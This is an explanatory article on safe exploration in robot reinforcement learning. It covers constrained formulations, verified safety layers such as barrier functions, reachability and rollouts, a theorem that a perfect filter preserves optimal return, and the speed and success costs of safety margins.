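# Safe exploration in robot reinforcement learning: whether robots can learn without accidents, and what it costs in task success

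## Why robots have accidents while they learn

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to teach robots to open doors and play table tennis. To improve, the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This is called exploration, and on a robot it sometimes ends in a collision, a fall or a broken part. Safe exploration is the study of how a robot can learn with few or no such accidents. An accident here means any event that the designer has ruled out in advance; many papers call this a violation or failure.

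OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory arm learning to assemble parts. At the start of training the arm may be "flailing randomly", because it has learned nothing yet, and it may hit people working nearby.

### An arm, a person and a target

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated version of that arm, which has six joints and stands on a table where a person does a repetitive job. The person's movements came from motion-capture recordings. The arm starts from a fixed position and has to bring its joints to a target position without hitting the person. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the arm reaches the target, when it collides, or after 100 steps.

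At each step the agent receives the state: the angles and speeds of the joints, the target, the position of the arm's tip, and the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to that tip. It then chooses an action, which changes the angle of each joint by at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). The arm carries out the action for up to a fifth of a second, and the agent receives a reward of 0 if the arm has reached the target and −1 if it has not. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from the state, in this case a small neural network. Learning means adjusting the network to increase the total reward in an episode.

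This sum is called the discounted return because later rewards count for less. With Thumm and Althoff's discount factor of 0.99, each reward counts one percent less than the one before it. An arm that reaches its goal after twenty steps at −1 each has a return of about −18, compared with about −63 for an arm that does not reach it before the time limit.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. The agent's aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

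$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that chance may bring while the robot follows $\pi$, and $T$ is the last step. The agent does not know the probabilities $P$. It can only act and see what follows.

This formula has no term for the person. A collision ends the sum, so the formula, taken literally, gives an early collision a good score. An arm that hits the person on its fifth step has lost only about 5 points. How far a learner exploits this depends on how its algorithm treats the end of an episode. Thumm and Althoff considered a separate collision penalty not strictly necessary, since a collision ends the episode anyway.

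### Why the accidents come early

The network starts with random weights, so its first actions are unrelated to the task. Thumm and Althoff drew the first 5,000 actions at random to explore more at the start. Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards the policy for varying its choices, so some randomness persists throughout training.

In one of the two experiments, a person stood in the way of the shortest path to the target. The baseline agent, which learned the task without any protection, collided in almost every episode of the first half of training and in about a quarter of the episodes after that. The 5,000 random actions at the start of training cannot explain so many collisions. Even if every early episode had ended after ten steps, those actions would have filled only the first 500 of the 6,000 episodes.

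Another cause is the slow way in which bad news travels through the agent's estimates. Many algorithms, soft actor-critic among them, maintain an action value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the simplest form of the method, each update moves this estimate towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. Suppose the designer sets a penalty of 100 for a collision. The first collision lowers the estimate for the last action before the impact, when the arm may already be moving too fast to stop. The action before that gets a lower estimate only when a later update carries the new value back by one step. Perhaps the arm could still have turned away ten steps before the impact. About 90 of the 100 points survive a journey of that length at a discount factor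 of 0.99, so the warning is strong once it arrives, but it has to get there first. Algorithms that store past steps and replay them can squeeze many updates out of one collision. Even so, the network has to tell the states that lead to an impact from the many similar ones that do not, and it needs examples of both.

Choosing the size of the penalty is also hard. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue there that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Even a fixed penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does not limit unsafe behaviour during training. Experiments in 2017 and 2018 had already encountered these problems. When Thumm and Althoff gave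 their baseline agent a large negative reward for collisions, its training did not improve.

A method can therefore produce a safe final policy without being safe during training. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in their review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, call for both kinds of safety, because people who work near the robot need a safe final policy and safety during learning prevents costly damage to the hardware. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes a large family of methods that include safety in the agent's objective but let it explore every state and action. Training can then be unsafe, especially at the beginning, though the policy usually becomes safer with enough steps. The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these methods similarly: they do not change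 the agent's actions during exploration, and they aim for a policy that eventually satisfies the constraints. That may be good enough in a simulator, but a physical robot can have real accidents before it learns such a policy.

### Three strengths of safety claim

Researchers mean different things when they call a learning method safe, and the differences are easiest to see in symbols. Let $c_t$ equal 1 if an accident occurs or continues at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Adding this cost function and a limit on the cost to a Markov decision process makes it a constrained Markov decision process. The reward still describes the task, and the cost describes what the robot must avoid. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine, and reckless driving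 is profitable if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

That is an expected-cost constraint, the weakest of the three claims. It limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour per episode:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d.$$

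Many papers discount the costs as well. A limit on the average cost still allows accidents in individual episodes. With $d=0.1$, one episode in ten may contain an unsafe step, or one in a hundred may contain ten. In practice the limits are often far looser. *CRAX*, a recent benchmark by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), describes the expected-cost constraint as the most widely adopted formulation in the field, and counts a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. Where each step of contact costs 1, a policy that counts as safe can average nearly 25 steps per episode in contact with an obstacle.

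A high-probability guarantee concerns the episode as a whole. It is a proof that an accident occurs with at most a small stated probability $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\left[c_0=c_1=\dots=c_T=0\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Brunke and colleagues specify the probability of safety for each step separately, which is a much weaker guarantee than the same probability for a whole episode. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a 100-step episode has only about a 90 percent chance of finishing without an accident.

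A hard guarantee leaves no room for chance. It is a proof that

$$c_t=0\quad\text{for every step } t \text{ and every disturbance that the assumptions allow}.$$

The guarantee holds only when the proof's assumptions do. For the arm beside the person, one assumption is that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second. If a hand moves faster, the guarantee no longer applies.

The expected-cost constraint implies the high-probability guarantee if the limit is tight enough. An episode with an accident contains at least one unsafe step, so if the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at most $\delta$, the probability of an accident is also at most $\delta$. An appendix to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to build a cost function and notes that the converse does not hold. For example, a policy might have an accident in one episode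 out of a thousand, but then remain in contact for fifty steps. Its accident probability is 0.001 and its expected cost is 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, so it meets a limit of 0.001 on the probability but violates the same limit on the expected cost.

Some formulations fall between these types. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists one in which the total cost of an episode must stay below a threshold with probability 1, so every episode may incur cost up to that limit but not beyond it. Any of these conditions can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy the robot follows while learning. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with the stricter case, in which the constraints must hold with probability 1 even during training.

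How strict a robot's safety constraints should be depends on how much harm an accident would do. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard constraints suit tasks in which a single violation is catastrophic, but they require accurate models and some tolerance for excess caution. Soft constraints suit exploration in simulation, or violations the robot can recover from, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit.

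### Counting accidents and successes

To compare two ways of training a robot, researchers need at least three measures, each with complications: the number of accidents during training, the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task, and the number of steps it needs to learn.

Early comparisons often counted how many times the agent entered a forbidden state during training. Ray and colleagues instead recommend dividing the sum of all costs by the number of steps, so that runs of different lengths can be compared. They concede that averaging over a very long run can hide a bad start. The total count is more informative for a robot that breaks when it falls.

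A test of the final policy does not measure the costs incurred during training. Ray and colleagues tested several constrained algorithms on the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym. On average, one of them, PPO-Lagrangian, finished training exceeding the cost limit by only 2.6 percent as much as the unconstrained agent did. Its cost rate over all of training, however, was about a quarter of the unconstrained agent's. The second figure is higher because it includes the early part of training and also counts the costs that the limit permits.

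The goal-reaching rate, or success rate, is the share of episodes the robot completes. It is related to the accident count. In Thumm and Althoff's set-up, a collision ends the episode, so every accident is also a failure to reach the target. Safety Gym records safety violations but lets the episode continue, so a robot can cross a forbidden area and still collect its reward. Careless behaviour therefore looks much more successful in Safety Gym. Safety Gym also sets a new goal whenever the robot reaches the old one, so researchers who use it usually report the return instead of a goal-reaching rate.

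The number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance matters much more on a real robot than in a fast simulator. Thumm and Althoff allowed up to 600,000 steps, and Tomilin and colleagues ran each of their experiments for 500 million. At the arm's pace of five actions a second, 600,000 steps would take about 33 hours and 500 million would take more than three years.

Many of the published comparisons use two families of simulated tasks. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, has three simple robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in cluttered surroundings, with separate reward and cost signals. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), rebuilds Safety Gym and adds more robots, camera-based tasks and multi-robot tasks. It also includes an analysis of 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

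### The safety layer

One way to prevent accidents during training is to leave the learning algorithm unchanged and put a safety layer, also called a shield or safety filter, between the policy and the robot. The layer checks each action the policy selects and changes it if the check fails, for example when the robot could no longer stop in time. The policy can then select actions with any degree of randomness, because the layer changes the unsafe ones before they reach the motors.

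Researchers disagree about how far to rely on a safety layer. Thumm and Althoff, among others, hold that a formally verified layer can prevent all accidents from the first step, and that the robot may even learn better because collisions no longer cut its episodes short. Other researchers stress the loss of speed and task success. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an existing method's safety layer hampers exploration and slows learning, particularly in the first rounds of training. Some researchers prefer to let the robot learn from experience what is dangerous and accept a few accidents, since this requires no model of the robot and its surroundings. Others train in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody, and then transfer the policy to the physical robot.

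## The case for a verified safety layer

Much of the research on safety layers that prevent every accident comes from two groups, Matthias Althoff's at the Technical University of Munich and Jaime Fernández Fisac's at Princeton University. Both hold that a robot with a sound model of the danger can complete its training without an accident. The Princeton group has also proved that, under certain conditions, the layer does not lower the robot's final performance.

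Krasowski and colleagues, from the Munich group, want hard safety guarantees for autonomous driving, robots that work with people, and energy grids. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that a probabilistic guarantee is not enough for cars, because many of the worst events on the road are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

### Braking in front of a wall

If a safety layer rejects an action only when the next state would be an accident, it intervenes too late. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates nothing now can still lead to a state from which the robot cannot avoid a catastrophe. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

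Suppose that a robot is driving straight at a wall. The wall is 0.40 m ahead, the robot's speed is 1.0 m/s, and it can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It chooses a new action every 0.1 s. If the distance is $d$, the speed $v$, the chosen acceleration $a$ and the length of a step $\Delta t$, then after one step

$$d' = d - v\,\Delta t - \tfrac12 a\,\Delta t^2,\qquad v' = v + a\,\Delta t .$$

The robot needs a distance of $v'^2/(2a_{\max})$ to stop from speed $v'$, where $a_{\max}$ is its maximum deceleration of 2 m/s². The layer compares this stopping distance with the remaining distance.

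| Proposed action | Speed after the step | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 1.2 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.36 m | reject |
| Coast | 1.0 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | allow |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 0.8 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.16 m | allow |

Accelerating would leave the robot 0.29 m from the wall at the end of the step, but a collision would then be unavoidable, so the layer rejects it. The robot can safely coast for one step but not two, because a second step at 1.0 m/s would leave only 0.20 m and it needs 0.25 m to stop. After the first coasting step, the layer therefore allows only braking at about 0.95 m/s² or harder.

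The guarantee for the whole of training follows by induction. The safe set is the set of states from which some sequence of actions avoids accidents indefinitely. For this robot, it contains every state with $d \ge v^2/(2a_{\max})$. The starting state is in the set because 0.40 m is more than 0.25 m. From any state in the set, braking as hard as possible reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount (by 9 cm in the first step, from 0.40 to 0.31 m and from 0.25 to 0.16 m). Full braking therefore keeps the robot in the set, so there is always at least one action that the layer can allow. Since the layer executes only actions that lead back into the set, every later state is also in the set, and the robot never drives into the wall, whatever actions the policy outputs.

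Krasowski and colleagues state the same argument for any robot. Let the check $\varphi(s,a)$ equal 1 if the layer has verified action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. It may equal 1 only if every state that can follow is free of accidents and has at least one verified action. A robot that starts in a state with a verified action then always has another one to take. The check may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

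Their definition does not require a verified action to exist after the last step of an episode. In a simulator, nothing happens after that step. But on a physical robot, a check that stops at the time limit could let the episode end with the robot moving at full speed 5 cm from the wall. The check therefore has to extend to a state where the robot can safely remain.

### What the model has to cover

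The induction guarantees safety only if the figures it uses are correct. Suppose the floor is wet, so the robot can brake at only 1.6 m/s², but the layer still assumes 2 m/s². The layer allows the coasting step, which leaves the robot 0.30 m from the wall at 1.0 m/s. The robot needs 0.31 m to stop, so even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at 0.2 m/s.

If the designer had entered 1.6 m/s² as the worst case, the layer would have rejected coasting and the robot would have stopped in time. Krasowski and colleagues require such a model, which they call conformant. It can be much simpler than reality as long as it covers every behaviour of the robot and its surroundings that matters for safety. They write that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists. Measurement errors must also stay within known bounds. If the robot's distance sensor can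 err by 6 cm, the wall may be only 0.34 m away, and after coasting the robot could be 0.24 m from it, which is too close.

People and other vehicles complicate the guarantee because they can cause collisions that the robot cannot prevent. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often weaken the specification to legal or passive safety, so a guarantee of zero accidents excludes unavoidable collisions caused by others.

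Hsu and colleagues say it is a misinterpretation to claim, as critics sometimes do, that such methods promise absolute safety and so set an impossible standard. They compare the assumptions behind a guarantee to the operational design domain of an automated car, meaning the roads, weather and times of day for which its makers designed it. This answers the charge of overpromising, but it also means that someone has to establish that the robot is operating within those limits, which the induction assumes.

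A correct safe set can still be too restrictive to be useful. Hsu and colleagues point out that in a static environment, the set of all collision-free positions at rest is a safe set, because a robot that stays still cannot collide with anything. They recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a provably safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. The designer therefore wants the maximal safe set, written $\Omega^*$, which contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever. In the wall example, the braking formula describes all of $\Omega^*$, because a robot with these brakes can do no better than brake immediately. For most robots, $\Omega^*$ is much harder to find.

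### Correcting an unsafe action

When the layer rejects an action, the robot has to do something else. Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods into action replacement, action projection and action masking.

Replacement discards the proposed action and substitutes one that the layer has verified:

$$a^{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

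The replacement function $\psi$ can call a fallback controller, which would brake fully in front of the wall, or draw a safe action at random. The random draw encourages exploration but requires computing the whole set of safe actions. A fallback controller needs only one safe action, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it the only feasible option when computing the whole set would take too long.

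Projection keeps the robot as close as possible to what the policy wanted. The layer solves

$$a^{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert \hat a-a\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s,\hat a)=1 .$$

When the robot is 0.40 m from the wall and moving at 1.0 m/s, the strongest acceleration that still leaves room to stop is about 0.87 m/s². If the policy proposes 2 m/s², the robot executes 0.87. This changes the proposed action as little as possible, but it takes the robot to the edge of the safe set, where it has exactly the distance it needs to stop and full braking is the only safe action left. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row left very little choice. Small numerical errors at the edge can also make the optimisation problem unsolvable, and the layer then needs a fallback controller anyway.

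Masking prevents the policy from proposing an unsafe action in the first place. With a finite list of actions, the layer sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)} .$$

If the policy would accelerate with probability 0.5, coast with 0.3 and brake with 0.2, the mask removes accelerating and leaves coasting with 0.6 and braking with 0.4. With continuous actions there is no list to cross items off. Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the full range of actions into the safe range instead. In one dimension, with a full range from $a_{\text{low}}$ to $a_{\text{high}}$ and a safe range from $u_{\text{low}}$ to $u_{\text{high}}$, the robot executes

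$$a^{\text{exec}}=u_{\text{low}}+(a-a_{\text{low}})\,\frac{u_{\text{high}}-u_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}} .$$

Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. This is a severe restriction for a robot near a wall. The full range runs from −2 to 2 m/s² and the safe range from −2 to 0.87, so the mask would have to shrink to between −0.87 and 0.87, which rules out hard braking. If the robot coasts for one more step, every safe action is a braking action, so no interval centred on zero fits within the safe range.

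The choice of correction also affects what the robot experiences during training. If an untrained policy picks its acceleration uniformly between −2 and 2, about 28 percent of its proposals exceed 0.87. Projection changes each of these to exactly 0.87, so the robot tries the boundary far more often than any action inside the safe range. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe actions, and a fallback controller turns them all into full braking.

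When the safety layer corrects an action, the agent can learn from either the action it proposed or the one the robot executed. Recording the executed action correctly describes what caused the outcome and suits algorithms that can learn from any stored experience, but it conflicts with algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the recorded actions come from the current policy. Recording the proposed action avoids this conflict by treating the layer as part of the environment, where pressing the accelerator near a wall can apply the brakes. A designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer intervenes, which generally helped in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues.

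### Control barrier functions

The formulas for correcting an action do not specify how the layer computes $\varphi$. In the wall example, a line of arithmetic is enough. A robot arm or a quadrotor needs more elaborate methods, and researchers mostly use control barrier functions, reachability analysis, or simulations of what would happen next.

A control barrier function $h(s)$ measures how much room the robot has left. It is positive inside the safe set and zero on the boundary. For the robot in front of the wall, the spare distance serves this purpose:

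$$h = d-\frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}},$$

which is 0.15 m at the start. The layer allows $h$ to fall, but only at a rate that goes to zero as $h$ does. For a system with dynamics $\dot s = m(s)+b(s)\,a$, in which the action enters linearly, the condition is

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\bigl(m(s)+b(s)\,a\bigr)\ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(s)\bigr),$$

where the left side is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. On the boundary the right side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall any further and the robot cannot leave the set.

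For the robot and the wall, the rate of change of $h$ is $-v(1+a/a_{\max})$. With $\alpha(h)=5h$, the condition at the start becomes $1+a/2\le 0.75$, so the robot must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more. With $\alpha(h)=10h$, it may accelerate at up to 1.0 m/s². By choosing $\alpha$, the designer sets how early and how gently the robot slows down. The condition is linear in the action, so finding the nearest allowed action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

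The second choice also illustrates a warning by Hsu and colleagues that a proof in continuous time does not automatically hold for a robot that acts in discrete steps. If the robot accelerates at 1.0 m/s² for a full 0.1 s, it ends 0.295 m from the wall but needs about 0.303 m to stop. The condition held at one check and failed before the next. A more cautious $\alpha$ or shorter steps would fix this.

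Finding $h$ is the main difficulty. Krasowski and colleagues call the search non-trivial, especially when obstacles move, and note that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Reachability analysis and rollouts

Reachability analysis computes which states the robot can reach. One version, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computes the maximal safe set before training. It starts with all states that are not accidents and removes those from which every action can lead straight into an accident. It then removes the states from which every action can lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove.

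For a robot at 1.0 m/s, the first pass removes all positions less than 0.09 m from the wall, because the robot travels that far in the first step even under full braking. The second pass moves the limit to 0.16 m, and the next three move it to 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25 m. Further passes leave it at 0.25 m, which is the stopping distance from the formula. If there is a disturbance such as wind, each pass uses the worst disturbance within the stated bounds.

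During training, the layer only has to look up whether the next state is in the set. But computing the set beforehand requires a grid over all state variables at once. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state variables. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) put it at six in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

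Set-based reachability analysis, which the Munich group uses, does not need the grid. The layer takes the current state and one planned sequence of actions, and computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the robot could reach under any allowed disturbance. If this region avoids all obstacles and ends inside a known safe set, the layer accepts the plan. For Thumm and Althoff's arm, the layer must also account for a person's movement. A hand moving at up to 2 m/s can travel 0.4 m in the 0.2 s that an action may last, so the layer has to allow for the hand being anywhere within 0.4 m of its starting position, or farther if the arm takes longer to stop.

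The regions usually have simple shapes to keep the calculation fast. A common choice is the zonotope, which consists of a centre $c$ plus any combination of the columns of a matrix $G$ with weights between −1 and 1. If linear inequalities $Cs\le q$ describe the safe set, the whole region lies inside it exactly when

$$Cc+\lvert CG\rvert\,\mathbf 1\le q .$$

The first term gives the centre's position relative to each boundary, and the second gives how far the region extends towards that boundary. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed for most such shapes grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But the region is usually larger than the set of states the robot can reach, so the layer rejects some actions that would have been safe.

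Simulated rollouts are easier still to set up. Before the robot executes an action, the layer simulates that action followed by the fallback controller. It accepts the action if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill, without an accident. The table for the robot and the wall is a rollout done by hand, with full braking as the fallback. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, explains that if the fallback stabilises the system, a simulation over a limited time gives the layer all the information it needs, so nobody has to compute the safe set in advance.

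The fallback controller determines how much the layer permits. If it braked at only 1 m/s², the robot would need 0.50 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, and the layer would treat a collision as unavoidable at a distance of 0.40 m even though the robot's brakes could easily stop it in time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three variants of the layer, Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, by the sets of states in which each leaves the policy's action unchanged.

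Model predictive safety filters search for a safe continuation instead of simulating a fixed one. At every step, the filter looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposal, violates no constraint and ends in a known safe set. If it finds one, the robot executes the first action. Otherwise, the robot continues with the sequence from the step before, which is still valid because it led to the safe set. The same induction applies, with the stored sequence replacing full braking.

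### Why a perfect layer costs nothing in the end

Oh and colleagues proved that a safety layer can override the policy during training without leaving the robot with a worse policy at the end, contrary to what many researchers assume. Krasowski and colleagues had earlier asked for more theory on how such layers affect convergence to an optimal policy.

Their theorem concerns a perfect safety layer, also called least-restrictive, a notion that Hsu and colleagues had already formulated for control in general. Let $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions after which every possible next state lies in the maximal safe set $\Omega^*$. If $L(s,a)$ is the action that the robot executes when the policy proposes $a$, the layer is perfect if, in every state in $\Omega^*$,

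$$L(s,a)\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad L(s,a)=a\ \text{ whenever } a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The robot therefore never executes an unsafe action, and the layer never changes a safe one.

Oh and colleagues compare two tasks. In the safety-critical task, the agent must choose the best policy among those that never cause an accident. In the filtered task, the agent may propose any action, but the robot executes only the layer's output. Let $V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and $V^*_{L}(s)$ be the highest expected returns in these two tasks when the robot starts in state $s$. The theorem's central claim is that these returns are equal for every starting state in $\Omega^*$.

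The proof begins by showing that no policy can avoid accidents with certainty from a state outside $\Omega^*$. If one could, we could add to $\Omega^*$ that state and every state the policy might visit from it. This would produce a larger safe set, but $\Omega^*$ is already the largest. A policy that sometimes takes an action that may lead out of $\Omega^*$ therefore risks an accident, so a policy that never causes an accident takes only actions in $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}$.

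Now run such a policy through the perfect layer. The layer leaves every one of its actions untouched, so the robot behaves exactly as before and collects the same return. Every safe policy thus survives in the filtered task, including the best one, and

$$V^*_{L}(s)\ \ge\ V^*_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Next take any policy at all in the filtered task, even a reckless one. Every action that the robot executes has passed through the layer and is safe. The policy and the layer together therefore amount to a safe policy, with the same return. No safe policy can do better than the best safe policy, so

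$$V^*_{L}(s)\ \le\ V^*_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Both inequalities can hold only if the two values are equal.

Oh and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the Bellman equation, which defines the best value of a state by the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows. For any estimate $V$ of the values of later states,

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\Bigl\{r\bigl(s,L(s,a)\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(s')\mid s,L(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr\}=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V(s')\mid s,a\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

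because the actions that come out of a perfect layer are exactly the safe ones. The two tasks have the same Bellman equation. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 that equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal values are the same.

The theorem also covers near-optimal policies. If training brings the agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered task, the robot's executed behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. The induction shows that training in the filtered task is free of accidents as long as every episode starts in $\Omega^*$. If the dynamics, the rewards and the layer do not change over time, the filtered task is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on all such processes also converges on this one, provided that it still explores enough through the layer.

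Oh and colleagues derive a simple procedure from this. The designer builds the layer once, trains the policy with any standard algorithm while the layer is active, and keeps the layer in place afterwards. The layer has to stay because training doesn't discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions if the layer always turns them into good ones, so the learned policy may drive the robot into a wall if someone removes the layer. The same layer can serve any number of tasks because it depends on the robot's dynamics and on what counts as an accident, not on the reward.

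### What the theorem leaves open

Few robots will ever have a perfect safety layer. Oh and colleagues did not have one in their own experiments, because their simulated car had 40 or 72 observation variables, far too many to calculate $\Omega^*$ exactly, so they trained neural networks to approximate it. No accidents occurred when the layer also used a rollout check, but some did without it.

If the layer accepts an unsafe action, the second half of the proof fails, because the executed behaviour is no longer safe. If the layer rejects a safe action, the robot is still safe but the first half fails, because the best safe policy may need that action. The layer that assumes braking of 1.6 m/s² rules out coasting at 0.40 m, so a robot with better brakes loses time on every approach.

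The argument still partly applies to a conservative layer. If the layer leaves every accepted action unchanged and always has an accepted action available, the same two steps prove that the best return in the filtered task equals the best return among policies that use only accepted actions. The robot's long-run loss is the gap between that return and the return of the best safe policy. The gap depends on the robot and the task, and the theorem doesn't limit it, since the argument holds even for a layer that never lets the robot move.

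The theorem also doesn't establish how fast the agent learns, only the performance it approaches as training continues. Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. Another result from the Munich group shows why the rate matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proved that the optimal values are the same whether the designer treats a projection layer as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They add that this offers limited practical guidance, because agents rarely find the optimal policy in tasks with continuous states and actions.

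Markgraf and colleagues identify an obstacle they call action aliasing. In front of the wall, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s² all become 0.87 after projection, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Suppose that coasting would be best and the policy currently proposes 1.5. The algorithm improves the policy by checking how the estimated return changes when the proposal changes a little. Above 0.87 the estimate is flat, so nothing in it steers the policy toward a lower proposal. They demonstrated this in a simplified version of a quadrotor task. With an accurate estimate of the return, 50 updates left the policy at an unsafe action whose projection was still not the best safe action. Without the layer, the same procedure found the best one. An inaccurate estimate can help, since its errors may give the flat region a slope.

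The common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, for example

$$w\,\lVert a-L(s,a)\rVert^2 ,$$

with a weight $w$ that the designer chooses. A proposal of 1.5 then costs more than a proposal of 1, and the policy has a reason to move towards the safe range. With a perfect layer this does not reduce the best attainable return. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so it never pays the penalty, and no other policy can overtake it by paying one. The penalty does change the return of every policy that still relies on corrections, and a badly chosen weight can lead the learning astray before the agent gets anywhere near the optimum.

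The theorem compares the protected robot with the best policy that never has an accident, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring safety. The best policy that ignores safety may perform much better. Suppose the robot in front of the wall has to touch it as quickly as possible. If it accelerates all the way, it arrives after about 0.31 s and crashes. If it has to arrive at a standstill, the fastest way is to accelerate briefly and then brake as hard as it can, which takes about 0.64 s. A perfect layer rules out the first manoeuvre and allows the agent to learn the second. The robot would need the extra third of a second with any method that prevents the crash.

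## The case that safety is paid for in speed and success

The theorem by Oh and colleagues holds for a perfect safety layer and an agent that has finished learning. Critics reply that real robots meet neither condition, and so learn more slowly or reach fewer goals. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, a paper on a safety layer for groups of robots, write that there is "inevitably some tradeoff between safety and good performance". Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that guaranteeing safety at every step may make exploration too cautious. Both groups build safety layers themselves, so they support the aim while objecting to the lost performance.

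### A margin that closes the corridor

Suppose a round robot 0.40 m wide has to drive through a corridor 0.60 m wide to reach its goal. Its position sensor can err by 0.05 m, its wheels can slip sideways by 0.03 m, and it can drift by 0.04 m before the safety layer reacts. To allow for all three, the designer sets the layer to keep the robot at least 0.12 m from every wall. The corridor leaves only 0.10 m on each side when the robot is in the middle, so the layer rejects every action that leads into it. However long the robot trains, it has no accidents and never reaches its goal.

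The layer's decision is correct by its own standard, because the robot would hit the wall if all three errors took their worst values in the same direction. But if the errors are independent and evenly spread within their bounds, they add up to more than 0.10 m only about 0.6 percent of the time. That is still too often for a designer who needs a hard guarantee, especially as the errors have many chances to add up during a single trip. For a designer who needs deliveries, however, the layer stops the robot from using a corridor that is nearly always passable. Whether the guarantee is worth the lost deliveries depends mostly on whether a collision would scratch the paint or injure someone.

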